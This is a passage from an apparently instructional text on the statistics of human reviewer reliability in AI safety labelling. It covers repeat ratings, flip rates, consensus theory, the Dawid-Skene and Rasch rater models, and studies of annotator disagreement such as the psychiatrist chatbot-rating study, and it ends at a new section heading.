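In the earlier scripts example, three reviewers had the same R_s of 0.82, which makes R_s² about 0.67. The reviewer who flags only the dangerous combination and the one who also uses an uncoded third feature would both have an r_tt of 1. The one with random lapses would have an r_tt of 0.67, which matches R_s², so a better model would have no stable variation left to explain.

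The split also shows how much accuracy a reviewer loses to inconsistency. E is the deviation from the reviewer's own average rating of an item, so it doesn't correlate with anything about the item, including whether it is dangerous. Only the stable part can correlate with the truth. Averaging the reviewer's ratings over many occasions would leave only that part, and achievement would rise from r_a to r_a/√r_tt. Achievement can't exceed 1, so r_a can't exceed √r_tt. This limit holds whatever C is, whereas the earlier limit of R_s applied only if C was zero.

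Reviewer A from the Lens Model example had an R_s of 0.6 and an achievement of 0.432. The table shows two values of r_tt compatible with these figures.

| r_tt | Stable but unmodelled | Random | Achievement without the random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

A slower pace or a second look could help A a great deal in the first case, but would help very little in the second, where A's apparently erratic behaviour is nearly all habit. The proportional gain is 58% in the first case and 3% in the second. It depends only on 1/√r_tt, which can be estimated from repeated ratings alone. The audit was needed only for the starting figure of 0.432.

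This method assumes that the reviewer doesn't remember the first rating, hasn't changed their mind, and is about equally erratic on both occasions. Remembering the first rating makes r_tt too high, so the analyst overestimates the stable part and may look for a cue that doesn't exist. If the reviewer's standards change more for some items than for others, r_tt is too low and the change looks like noise. The analyst should calculate R_s² on items that weren't used to fit the rule, because reusing the same items inflates R_s² and makes the stable remainder look too small or even negative.

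A small sample may not show which part is larger. With 25 repeated items, the number Roose and Doherty used in their salary study, an observed r_tt of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.91. If R_s² is 0.50, the random and stable parts could then each be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.41. With 100 repeated items, the interval for r_tt narrows to between 0.72 and 0.86.

A low r_tt also doesn't always mean the reviewer was careless. A reviewer who has to guess because the screen doesn't show a fact they need may guess differently each time.

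### Level, pattern and occasion noise

When several reviewers rate the same items, repeats also show how much of the disagreement between them comes from passing circumstances. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide disagreement into several kinds, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain for radiation oncologists, the doctors who outline tumours on scans and plan radiation treatment. The division uses two equations:

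mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, and system noise is the variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Level noise comes from some people being consistently stricter than others. For example, one oncologist may always draw larger outlines. Pattern noise comes from people responding differently to particular cases, such as when an oncologist draws larger outlines only for one type of tumour. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise caused by temporary factors such as fatigue or time pressure.

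One round of ratings can separate level noise from pattern noise, but it can't separate occasion noise from stable differences over particular cases. In an invented example, reviewers rate outputs from 0 to 100, with level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8. System noise is then √(36 + 64) = 10 points. When a reviewer rates the same item twice, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Both ratings contain occasion noise, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of occasion noise. Occasion noise is therefore 7.1/√2, or about 5 points.

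| Source of disagreement | Variance | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 36 | Adjusting for each reviewer's average strictness |
| Stable pattern | 39 | Agreeing on how to treat particular kinds of case |
| Occasion | 25 | Averaging repeated ratings, or a slower pace |

Even perfect rest would remove only a quarter of this variance. The mean squared error is at least 100, because bias can only add to system noise, but we can't say how much it adds without the criterion.

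In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) report that five experts rated answers from an AI agent that helps chemists design molecules. When the experts judged whether the agent had stayed within its intended scope, one marked only one of 30 answers as "below target", while another marked 13. This difference looks much like level noise, and Granqvist and colleagues attribute it to different interpretations of the rubric.

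Repeating items could also help explain disagreements in safety reviews. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts who helped safety-test mental-health AI agreed poorly on every factor. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.087, where 1 is perfect. The paper's qualitative evidence suggests that the experts held different positions on what AI should do there. If that fully explains the disagreement, each expert should give the same ratings when items are repeated. If the experts contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other, there would have to be another reason.

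Repeated items can reveal occasion noise, such as the effect of a reviewer's mood on a given day, only if the copies appear in different sessions. A reviewer who is in a bad mood all Monday may rate everything harshly that day, so two copies of an item shown that Monday would get equally harsh ratings.

### The flip rate for yes-or-no labels

For safe-or-unsafe labels, repeat agreement is the share p of items that get the same label twice. The flip rate e is the chance that a reviewer departs from their own settled answer. Two labels match if the reviewer flips on neither occasion or on both:

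p = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the flip rate gives

e = (1 − √(2p − 1)) / 2

If 82% of the labels match, the flip rate e is (1 − √0.64)/2, or 10%. A flip rate of 90% would produce the same agreement, but e can't exceed 50% because the settled answer is by definition the one the reviewer gives more often. Small samples also make this estimate imprecise. If 41 of 50 labels match, the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from about 4% to 17%.

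The formula assumes that flips on the two occasions are independent. If a reviewer has a flip rate of 20%, fresh answers would match the first ones 68% of the time. But if the reviewer remembers and repeats half of the first answers, the observed agreement rises to 84%, and the formula gives a flip rate of only 9%.

The formula also assumes the same flip rate for every item, which is unlikely. A reviewer might be completely settled on 64% of items and choose either label with equal probability on the rest. The labels would match on all of the settled items and half of the others, so agreement would again be 82%, but the average flip rate would be 18% instead of 10%. An agreement of 82% therefore means that the average flip rate is between 10% and 18%. The reviewer's accuracy can be at most 90% if the flips are spread evenly, and at most 82% if they are concentrated on items labelled at random.

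Showing each item four times would distinguish these cases. Labels would split two against two on about 5% of items if the flips were spread evenly, and on 13.5% if they were concentrated. Three showings wouldn't be enough, because all three labels would match on 73% of items in both cases.

Some preferences seem to be more stable than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people chose again between the same pairs of responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", so the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. If we treat these as two-way choices, the average flip rate was between 20% and 32%, but this is approximate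 because people could also answer "about the same".

Flips can be more common in one direction than the other, and in safety review it is much more dangerous to pass an unsafe output than to reject a safe one. Suppose a reviewer's settled answer is "unsafe" for 10% of outputs, but they pass these outputs 40% of the time. They reject the other outputs only 2% of the time. Repeat agreement is 92%, and the formula gives a flip rate of only 4%. But if we repeat only the outputs that the reviewer rejected the first time, they will reject just 47% of them again. An organisation that wants to know how reliably its reviewers catch unsafe outputs should therefore repeat a larger share of rejected items and report their results separately.

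Some reviewers also agree with themselves by doing almost nothing. Someone who marks 5% of outputs unsafe at random will give matching labels 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Percent self-agreement, the measure that *CQA-Eval* (2025) uses for repeated reviews of AI answers to medical questions, would make this person look reliable. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_c is the agreement expected by chance. For the random reviewer, p and p_c are both 0.905, so kappa is zero.

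### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A reviewer who gives every output nearly the same score is consistent but useless. Weiss and Shanteau therefore argued in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) that experts have to do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines these requirements in a ratio:

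CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For m items rated twice, the usual calculation is

discrimination = 2 × Σ(item's mean rating − overall mean)² / (m − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(difference between the item's two ratings)² / (2m)

In an invented example, four reviewers rate the severity of four responses from 0 to 10 on two occasions.

| Reviewer | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
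|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 7, 6 | 9, 9 | 16.3 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Erratic | 2, 6 | 4, 1 | 7, 5 | 9, 6 | 9.7 | 4.75 | 2.0 |
| Gives everything about 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Scores by length | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 6, 5 | 12.8 | 0.125 | 102 |

The careful reviewer and the one who rates everything about 5 each change two ratings by one point, so they are equally inconsistent. Their index scores differ because only the careful reviewer distinguishes between the responses.

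With two ratings per item, the CWS index contains the same information as a repeat correlation. For the version of r_tt that counts drift as inconsistency, r_tt = (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1), so an r_tt of 0.80 corresponds to a CWS of 9. Both measures rise when the items are more varied, so scores are comparable only between reviewers who rated the same items.

Researchers have tested the index in two ways. One is to check whether it changes as a measure of skill should. In simulated air traffic control, the index fell when researchers added planes, and it rose with training. It kept rising after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had stopped improving. This test relies on the assumptions that more planes make the task harder and that training works, which are reasonable here.

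The other way is to use a task with correct answers and compare the index with accuracy. In one experiment, 20 college students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads after seeing them for a few seconds, and answered every problem twice. The students' ranking by the index correlated at 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy, though the index was poor at showing which problems were harder. In another experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The index used only how far the ball travelled, not where the target was, but its ranking of the golfers still correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. With so few golfers, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Closeness to the group's average shot correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89.

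These results are encouraging, but everyone in the experiments knew what they were trying to do. The students knew what a sum was, and the golfers could see the target. People with the right goal differ mainly in how well they carry it out, and the index is a good measure of that difference. Safety reviewers may have the wrong goal. A golfer who consistently hits the ball half as far as necessary gets the same index as one who hits it the right distance. Similarly, a reviewer who consistently reverses the severity scale gets the same index as one who uses it correctly.

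The last reviewer in the table has the highest index. The responses contain 100, 400, 200 and 300 words, and this reviewer gives one point of severity for every 50 words, with one slip in the second round. Length is easy to judge, so the reviewer discriminates sharply between responses and is almost perfectly consistent. Without the slip, the index would be infinite. A careful assessment of danger is harder to repeat exactly, so the index puts careful reviewers at a disadvantage. Anyone who selects reviewers by this index should first check their fitted rules for heavy weights on features that the policy doesn't mention.

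### What repeat ratings of AI outputs have found

The small studies that repeat identical items mostly concern quality, similarity or personal preference, while the evidence on safety comes from prompts that are alike but not identical. In the drug-discovery evaluation, Granqvist and colleagues hid five duplicates among 35 questions and had each expert score the agent's answers on four dimensions. The two scores for a duplicated question matched exactly 82% of the time. Each dimension had three possible scores, so this figure doesn't imply a 10% flip rate, as it would for yes-or-no labels.

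In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for instability in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains the 1-to-100 ratings of chatbot responses that Chen and colleagues also analysed. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

| Study | What people judged | Repeats | Result | About safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred response | 10 people, 75 comparisons, after three days | Same preference in 68.0% | No |
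| Granqvist and colleagues | Quality of a drug-discovery agent's answers | 5 experts, 5 questions | 82% exact agreement, weighted kappa 0.69 | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two responses | 8 people, 3 pairs each, in reversed order | Exact matches in 16 of 24 for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning | No |
| *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* | Representation of a disability community | 1 person, after six months | Weighted kappa 0.54 | No |
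| Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM | Chatbot responses | 44 cases, selected for large differences | No agreement rate | Mostly not |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, PluriHarms | Harmfulness of prompts | 281 comparisons of similar prompts | Within 15 points in 70.8% | Yes |

None of the studies in the table reports a repeat agreement rate for identical safety items. Agreement was high in Qiu and colleagues' study, where no rating moved by more than one point out of five, but this is weak evidence of how consistently reviewers would judge whether code is exploitable. The annotators in that study had everything they needed on the screen, and the repeated items appeared soon enough for some annotators to remember them.

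In PRISM, one participant scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Another participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These are among 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show that large changes happen but not how often. The context may also have changed between ratings. Several models could answer the same opening prompt, so a greeting could have scored 10 beside better answers and 100 beside worse ones. A proper repeat would keep the alternatives and the preceding conversation the same.

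Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that, lapses aside, people sometimes answer a question without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In a 1964 study, Converse found that people's answers to several political questions had little relation to their own answers at another time. People may also construct an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. The answer about Kanye might seem balanced one day and evasive another, and both views are defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They based this on the content and the scores, without asking participants what they were thinking, so the counts are tentative.

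The distinction matters for the flip rate because a reviewer with no opinion has no settled answer to change. Extra rest won't help such a reviewer, though a clearer policy might. A reviewer with a weak preference, who chooses response A 75% of the time, will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, but their answers still contain useful information about which response they favour.

In PluriHarms, annotators never rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing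 automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording rather than the underlying meaning. That may be right, but the annotator's judgement could still be stable. An annotator who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might always react to "ignoring alarms" and always overlook "suppressing automatic shutdown". This annotator would lack knowledge but might give exactly the same two ratings again. Repeating each prompt both word for word and in different words would separate the two explanations. Changes between identical copies measure random variation, and any additional changes between different wordings show that the annotator is responding to the wording.

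Annotators with above-average inconsistency also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points, and removing them changed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. The scale may explain part of this relationship, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent annotators would also remove people who sincerely hold a more lenient standard. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better models.

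They recommend checking whether a person's answers stay the same over time, across equivalent wordings and when the order changes, and whether the person takes a consistent position on related items. They acknowledge that an annotator can pass all of these checks while always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Finding that kind of error requires asking annotators how they understand the question, or testing whether different groups interpret it differently.

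## Inferring competence from agreement between reviewers

Comparing a reviewer's answers with those of colleagues may expose a mistake the reviewer makes every time, because some colleagues may know the right answer. Several methods use agreement between reviewers to estimate how often each one is right, without needing an answer key. All but one rely on an assumption about why people agree, and that assumption often fails in safety review.

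### Consensus theory

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about their culture, because they know neither the correct answers nor how much each person knows. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a theory for estimating both. It cites research by Boster, who guided Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each kind of manioc, a root crop. People who know the names give the same answers, while people who don't know them make different guesses, so Boster took agreement with others as a sign of knowledge.

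Romney and colleagues define a person's competence, D, as the probability that the person knows the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know guesses among the L possible answers, so

accuracy = D + (1 − D)/L

With two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", accuracy is (1 + D)/2.

The theory's three main assumptions are that every question has one correct answer for everyone, that people's errors are independent, and that each person is equally competent on every question, which means that all the questions are equally hard. The simplest version also assumes that people who guess don't favour any particular answer.

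Two reviewers, i and j, are certain to give matching labels if both know the answer, which happens with probability D_i·D_j. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. If m_ij is the share of items on which their labels match, then

m_ij = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/2

2m_ij − 1 = D_i·D_j

In an invented example, Reviewers 1 and 2 match on 82% of items, and Reviewer 3 matches each of them on 74%. The products of their competences are then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns:

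D_1 = √(0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48) = 0.8

D_2 = √(0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48) = 0.8

D_3 = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64) = 0.6

Reviewers 1 and 2 are therefore right 90% of the time and Reviewer 3 is right 80% of the time. Consensus theory rules out the reversed accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% because it requires D to be at least 0.

The method then estimates the correct answers by giving more weight to more competent people. For two labels, the weight of each vote is the logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D). A reviewer who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The better reviewer can therefore outvote two of the weaker ones, which a simple majority vote would not allow. If only one person on a panel knows about MD5, that person's answer could prevail, as long as their estimated competence is high enough.

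Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar cultural domains with as few as four people. But with few items, differences in estimated competence can easily arise by chance. If the three reviewers label 100 items, each estimated accuracy has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so even a gap between 80% and 90% could be due to chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* points out that many uses of competence estimates assume that differences in the estimates reflect real differences in knowledge.

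A more basic difficulty is that the theory was designed for questions about culture, where agreement and correctness are closely related. A manioc plant's Aguaruna name is correct because Aguaruna people use it, but code can be exploitable even if every reviewer calls it safe. Some anthropologists doubt the theory even for questions about culture. *Culture as Consensus* (1999), a critique with the same main title as the original paper, questions whether researchers can find one true account of a culture among conflicting reports.

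### Knowledge and stability in one number

A reviewer can have a low D because they don't know the answers or because they know them but apply that knowledge erratically. Romney and colleagues' formula doesn't separate these causes, but we can do so by combining it with the flip rate, e, from repeated items. The derivation that follows isn't part of consensus theory. It starts from the earlier formula for accuracy, in which s is the share of settled answers that are right:

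a = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

Multiplying by two and subtracting one gives

2a − 1 = (2s − 1)(1 − 2e)

The left side is D, so dividing D by 1 − 2e gives the competence the reviewer would have if they always gave their settled answers. If all three reviewers have a flip rate of 10%, then 1 − 2e is 0.8.

| | D | Accuracy | D/(1 − 2e) | Settled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 1.0 | 100% |
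| Reviewer 2 | 0.8 | 90% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.75 | 87.5% |

Reviewers 1 and 2 make mistakes only because they are inconsistent, so a slower pace or a second look could in principle remove all their errors. Reviewer 3 is just as inconsistent but also has settled wrong answers on one item in eight, which rest would not correct.

The repeat agreement rates show why. With a flip rate of 10%, a reviewer gives the same label twice on 82% of items. Reviewers 1 and 2 also agree with each other on 82% of items, so under the formula, random flips account for all of their disagreement and they have no settled differences. Reviewer 3 agrees with them on only 74%.

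The calculation depends heavily on the flip rate, which we can only estimate as between about 4% and 17% from 50 repeated items. At 4%, Reviewers 1 and 2 would each be right in 93% of their settled answers, and Reviewer 3 in 83%. At 17%, Reviewers 1 and 2 would each have a corrected competence of 1.21, which is impossible. A value above 1 indicates that one of the estimates is too imprecise or that an assumption has failed. For example, a confusing item might make several reviewers slip at once, and then their flips wouldn't be independent.

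Boster also tested his informants twice, and those who agreed most with other people gave the most consistent answers across the two tests. He and Romney and colleagues see this as support for inferring knowledge from consensus. But the formula predicts the same pattern among people who know the same amount and differ only in how consistently they answer, because an erratic person agrees less often both with others and with their own earlier answers.

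### A test on X-rays

Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, applied consensus theory to people reading elbow X-rays. They compared its estimates of each rater's competence and of the diagnoses with estimates from follow-up data. They also simulated 1,200 data sets to test the effect of rater bias, meaning a difference between a rater's sensitivity (the share of true cases they identify) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they clear). When the raters were highly competent, the estimates of their competence and of the diagnoses were accurate even with bias.

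This is good evidence that the method can work, but an organisation would need to know that its reviewers' competence is high before using the method to estimate it. Bias of this kind also differs from a shared error, because two people can both be too lenient and still overlook different cases.

Even an accurate estimate of overall competence can hide how often reviewers miss unsafe outputs, which matters most in safety review. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, and two reviewers each catch 60% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly reject 2% of the safe ones. If they err independently, they agree on 91.7% of outputs, and consensus theory estimates each reviewer's accuracy at 95.6%. That is close to their actual accuracy of 94.2%, but it doesn't show that each reviewer misses 40% of the unsafe outputs.

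### Dawid and Skene's separate error rates

Corrada-Emmanuel credits Dawid and Skene's 1979 model as the first method for grading doctors without knowing the truth about their cases. The model gives each reviewer separate error rates for safe and unsafe items, and an algorithm estimates these rates in four steps.

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how common unsafe items are and how often each reviewer gives each label to safe and unsafe items.
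3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of unsafe items. Let U be the probability of the observed labels if the item is unsafe, and V their probability if it is safe. Because the model assumes independent errors, U and V are simply products of the individual reviewers' probabilities. Then

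P(unsafe) = π·U / (π·U + (1 − π)·V)

Suppose a third reviewer with the same error rates joins the two above, and only one of the three rejects an output. Then U = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 and V = 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.019, so the probability that the output is unsafe is 36%, yet a majority vote would pass it. If two reviewers reject it, the probability is 98%. Over many outputs, a majority vote would catch 65% of the unsafe ones. Rejecting every output that at least one reviewer rejects would catch 94%, but would also reject 6% of the safe ones.

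These figures are only as reliable as the assumption of independence, and three reviewers aren't enough to test it. With two labels, the model has seven unknowns: the share of unsafe items and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of labels, but the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they give only seven independent facts. A model with as many unknowns as facts can usually fit the data perfectly even if its assumptions are false. A fourth reviewer increases the unknowns to nine and the facts to fifteen, which leaves six facts to test the model with.

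### Rater models from psychometrics

Testing organisations have long had to combine essay marks from strict and lenient examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to people rating AI outputs. It predicts how likely rater j is to give output n a grade of k instead of k − 1 on criterion i:

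log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

Here θ_n is the quality of the output, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_j is the rater's severity. The thresholds τ_jk describe how the rater uses the scale, such as whether they avoid the highest and lowest grades.

Suppose there are only two grades, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and both δ and τ are zero. An output with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of an "acceptable" grade from a rater of average severity (ρ = 0). The chance is 50% with a stricter rater (ρ = 1) and 88% with a more lenient one (ρ = −1). Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, it can correct for cases where an output happened to get a strict rater.

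Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale when judging many of the systems. Adjusting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. But part of the change came from the scoring model itself, which swapped the systems in second and third place even without rater terms. No independent ranking exists to show whether the adjusted one is better.

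The model needs raters whose work overlaps. If one team rates only Monday's outputs and another only Tuesday's, higher scores on Monday could mean better outputs or more lenient raters. Overlap shows how raters differ in severity, but not how severe they should be, so a rater with a high severity estimate may be the only one who has noticed the danger. Adding the same amount to every θ and every ρ leaves all predictions unchanged, so a team that is far too lenient looks the same as a well-calibrated team rating better outputs.

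### What follows from logic alone

Corrada-Emmanuel's checks, which use disagreements to rule out some accuracies, don't require independent errors, so they show how much a competence estimate depends on that assumption. In the example of Reviewers 1, 2 and 3, the matches imply that all three agree on 65% of items and split two against one on the other 35%. On each unanimous item, all three are right or all three are wrong, and on each split item, one or two of them are right. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

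Consensus theory estimates the reviewers' accuracy at 87%, almost at the top of this range. If the reviewers err independently, as the theory assumes, all three would be wrong together on only 0.2% of items, so practically every unanimous answer would be correct. The logical check does not rule out that every unanimous answer is wrong.

Tallies of labels can be informative even without item-by-item comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel analysed 25 comparisons between chatbot responses from MT-Bench. One grader preferred the first response 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other grader's tallies were 4, 18 and 3. A grader can't be right about a label more often than they used it, so the smaller tally for each label limits what both can achieve. The smaller tallies are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17. If both graders were right on at least a share x of the items in each category,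 25x couldn't exceed 17, so x couldn't exceed 68%. A requirement of 70% would therefore set off an alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% would do so, but this seems to be a mistake, because if the correct tallies were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of every category.

According to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), an alarm that at least one grader falls short can't be false if the questions have correct answers. But the alarm doesn't identify which grader falls short, and it may instead have gone off because the questions have no correct answers. A proposed answer key can be added to the calculation as another grader. If that sets off an alarm that was silent before, either the key or one of the graders must be wrong.

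### How shared errors inflate competence

Now suppose Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 share a misconception that reverses their usual answers on 20% of items. On those items, Reviewers 1 and 2 are right 10% of the time and Reviewer 3 is right 20% of the time. Each pair still agrees exactly as often as before, because reversing both reviewers' answers doesn't change whether they match. In another version, only Reviewers 1 and 2 have the misconception, and Reviewer 3 is right 80% of the time on every kind of item.

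| | Reviewer 1: estimated, true | Reviewer 2: estimated, true | Reviewer 3: estimated, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 80% |
| All three share the misconception | 90%, 74% | 90%, 74% | 80%, 68% |
| Only Reviewers 1 and 2 share it | 90%, 74% | 90%, 74% | 68%, 80% |

When all three reviewers share the misconception, consensus theory overstates their accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points, and the error can't be detected from the labels. The result is arguably worse when Reviewer 3 doesn't share the misconception. Reviewer 3 is then the most accurate of the three, but the theory ranks them last because it treats their disagreement with the others as ignorance. A weighted vote would then give the most accurate reviewer the least weight.

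The misconception also distorts the correction for instability. With a flip rate of 10%, the calculation would still put the accuracy of Reviewers 1 and 2's settled answers at 100%, although 20% are wrong.

Reviewers' competence can look too high even without a common misconception. Suppose two reviewers know the answer to the same 64% of items and guess on the rest. Each is 82% accurate, and they agree on 82% of items. Under consensus theory's assumption that all items are equally hard, that rate of agreement implies an accuracy of 90%.

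In the corresponding formula for graded ratings, the correlation between two reviewers equals the product of their achievements. Reviewer B from the Lens Model example and B's colleague both looked only at permissions, and their ratings correlated at 0.81. If we assume independent errors and equal achievement, the formula gives each of them an achievement of √0.81 = 0.9, but their true achievement was 0.432. The 0.9 is their consistency, R_s, because people who follow the same rule disagree only when they apply it erratically.

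A fourth reviewer can sometimes reveal a shared error. Let c_ij stand for 2m_ij − 1. If errors are independent, c_12·c_34 must equal c_13·c_24, because both are the product of all four competences. Suppose Reviewer 4 is as accurate as Reviewer 3 and doesn't share the misconception of Reviewers 1 and 2. Then c_12·c_34 is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23, while c_13·c_24 is 0.288 × 0.288 = 0.08. The mismatch shows that the errors aren't independent, but not which pair is mistaken, because every m_ij would be unchanged if Reviewers 3 and 4 had the misconception instead. If all four had it, the two products would be equal and the test would not detect it. It therefore helps to choose reviewers whose training and experience differ.

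### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Reviewers can also split into groups that disagree without anyone being mistaken, which may explain the poor agreement between the mental-health experts mentioned earlier. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental-health problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which of four language models had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

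The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses. They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for less agreement than chance.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
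| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings fell below 0.40 on all eight factors, which is poor by a common guideline. Psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

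In the interviews, Psychiatrist A said they first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would drive people away before they sought help. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

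Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks, not measurement error. The evidence is strongest for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 and was surprised that so few contained the reminder. A strict but clear rule would produce this pattern. An analyst could test whether C followed such a rule by coding which responses contain a reminder and checking whether C scored those higher.

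Psychiatrist C's scores hardly depended on psychiatrist A's. The paper notes that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. The negative alpha is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests that one psychiatrist scored high when others scored low. Nearly all of the gap between A and C is a difference in their overall level of scoring, known as severity in psychometric rater models. We can't tell from this difference whether C's standard is too strict.

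The case for coherent frameworks is weaker for the other factors. The paper argues that C was also the strictest about harm, with average scores of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. This assumes that higher scores mean more harm, but the paper also says that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw the least harm of the three. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B may have let a general impression of each response determine both. Psychometricians call this a halo effect and usually treat it as an error.

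The psychiatrists also lacked information about the user. B pointed out that the same response might help one patient and harm another, and that each rater may imagine a different person. Some of their disagreement might disappear if the rating screen described the user. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so we don't know how stable their ratings were.

Asking more psychiatrists wouldn't settle the matter. According to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and their answers on safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This suggests that the original three weren't unusual, though guessing would also produce an even split. Averaging the ratings of about 32 psychiatrists like those in the study would raise the ICC for boundaries to 0.75, which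 the guideline calls excellent. That average would very reliably measure the psychiatrists' average standard, but no individual psychiatrist might actually hold that standard.

### Items with more than one reasonable answer

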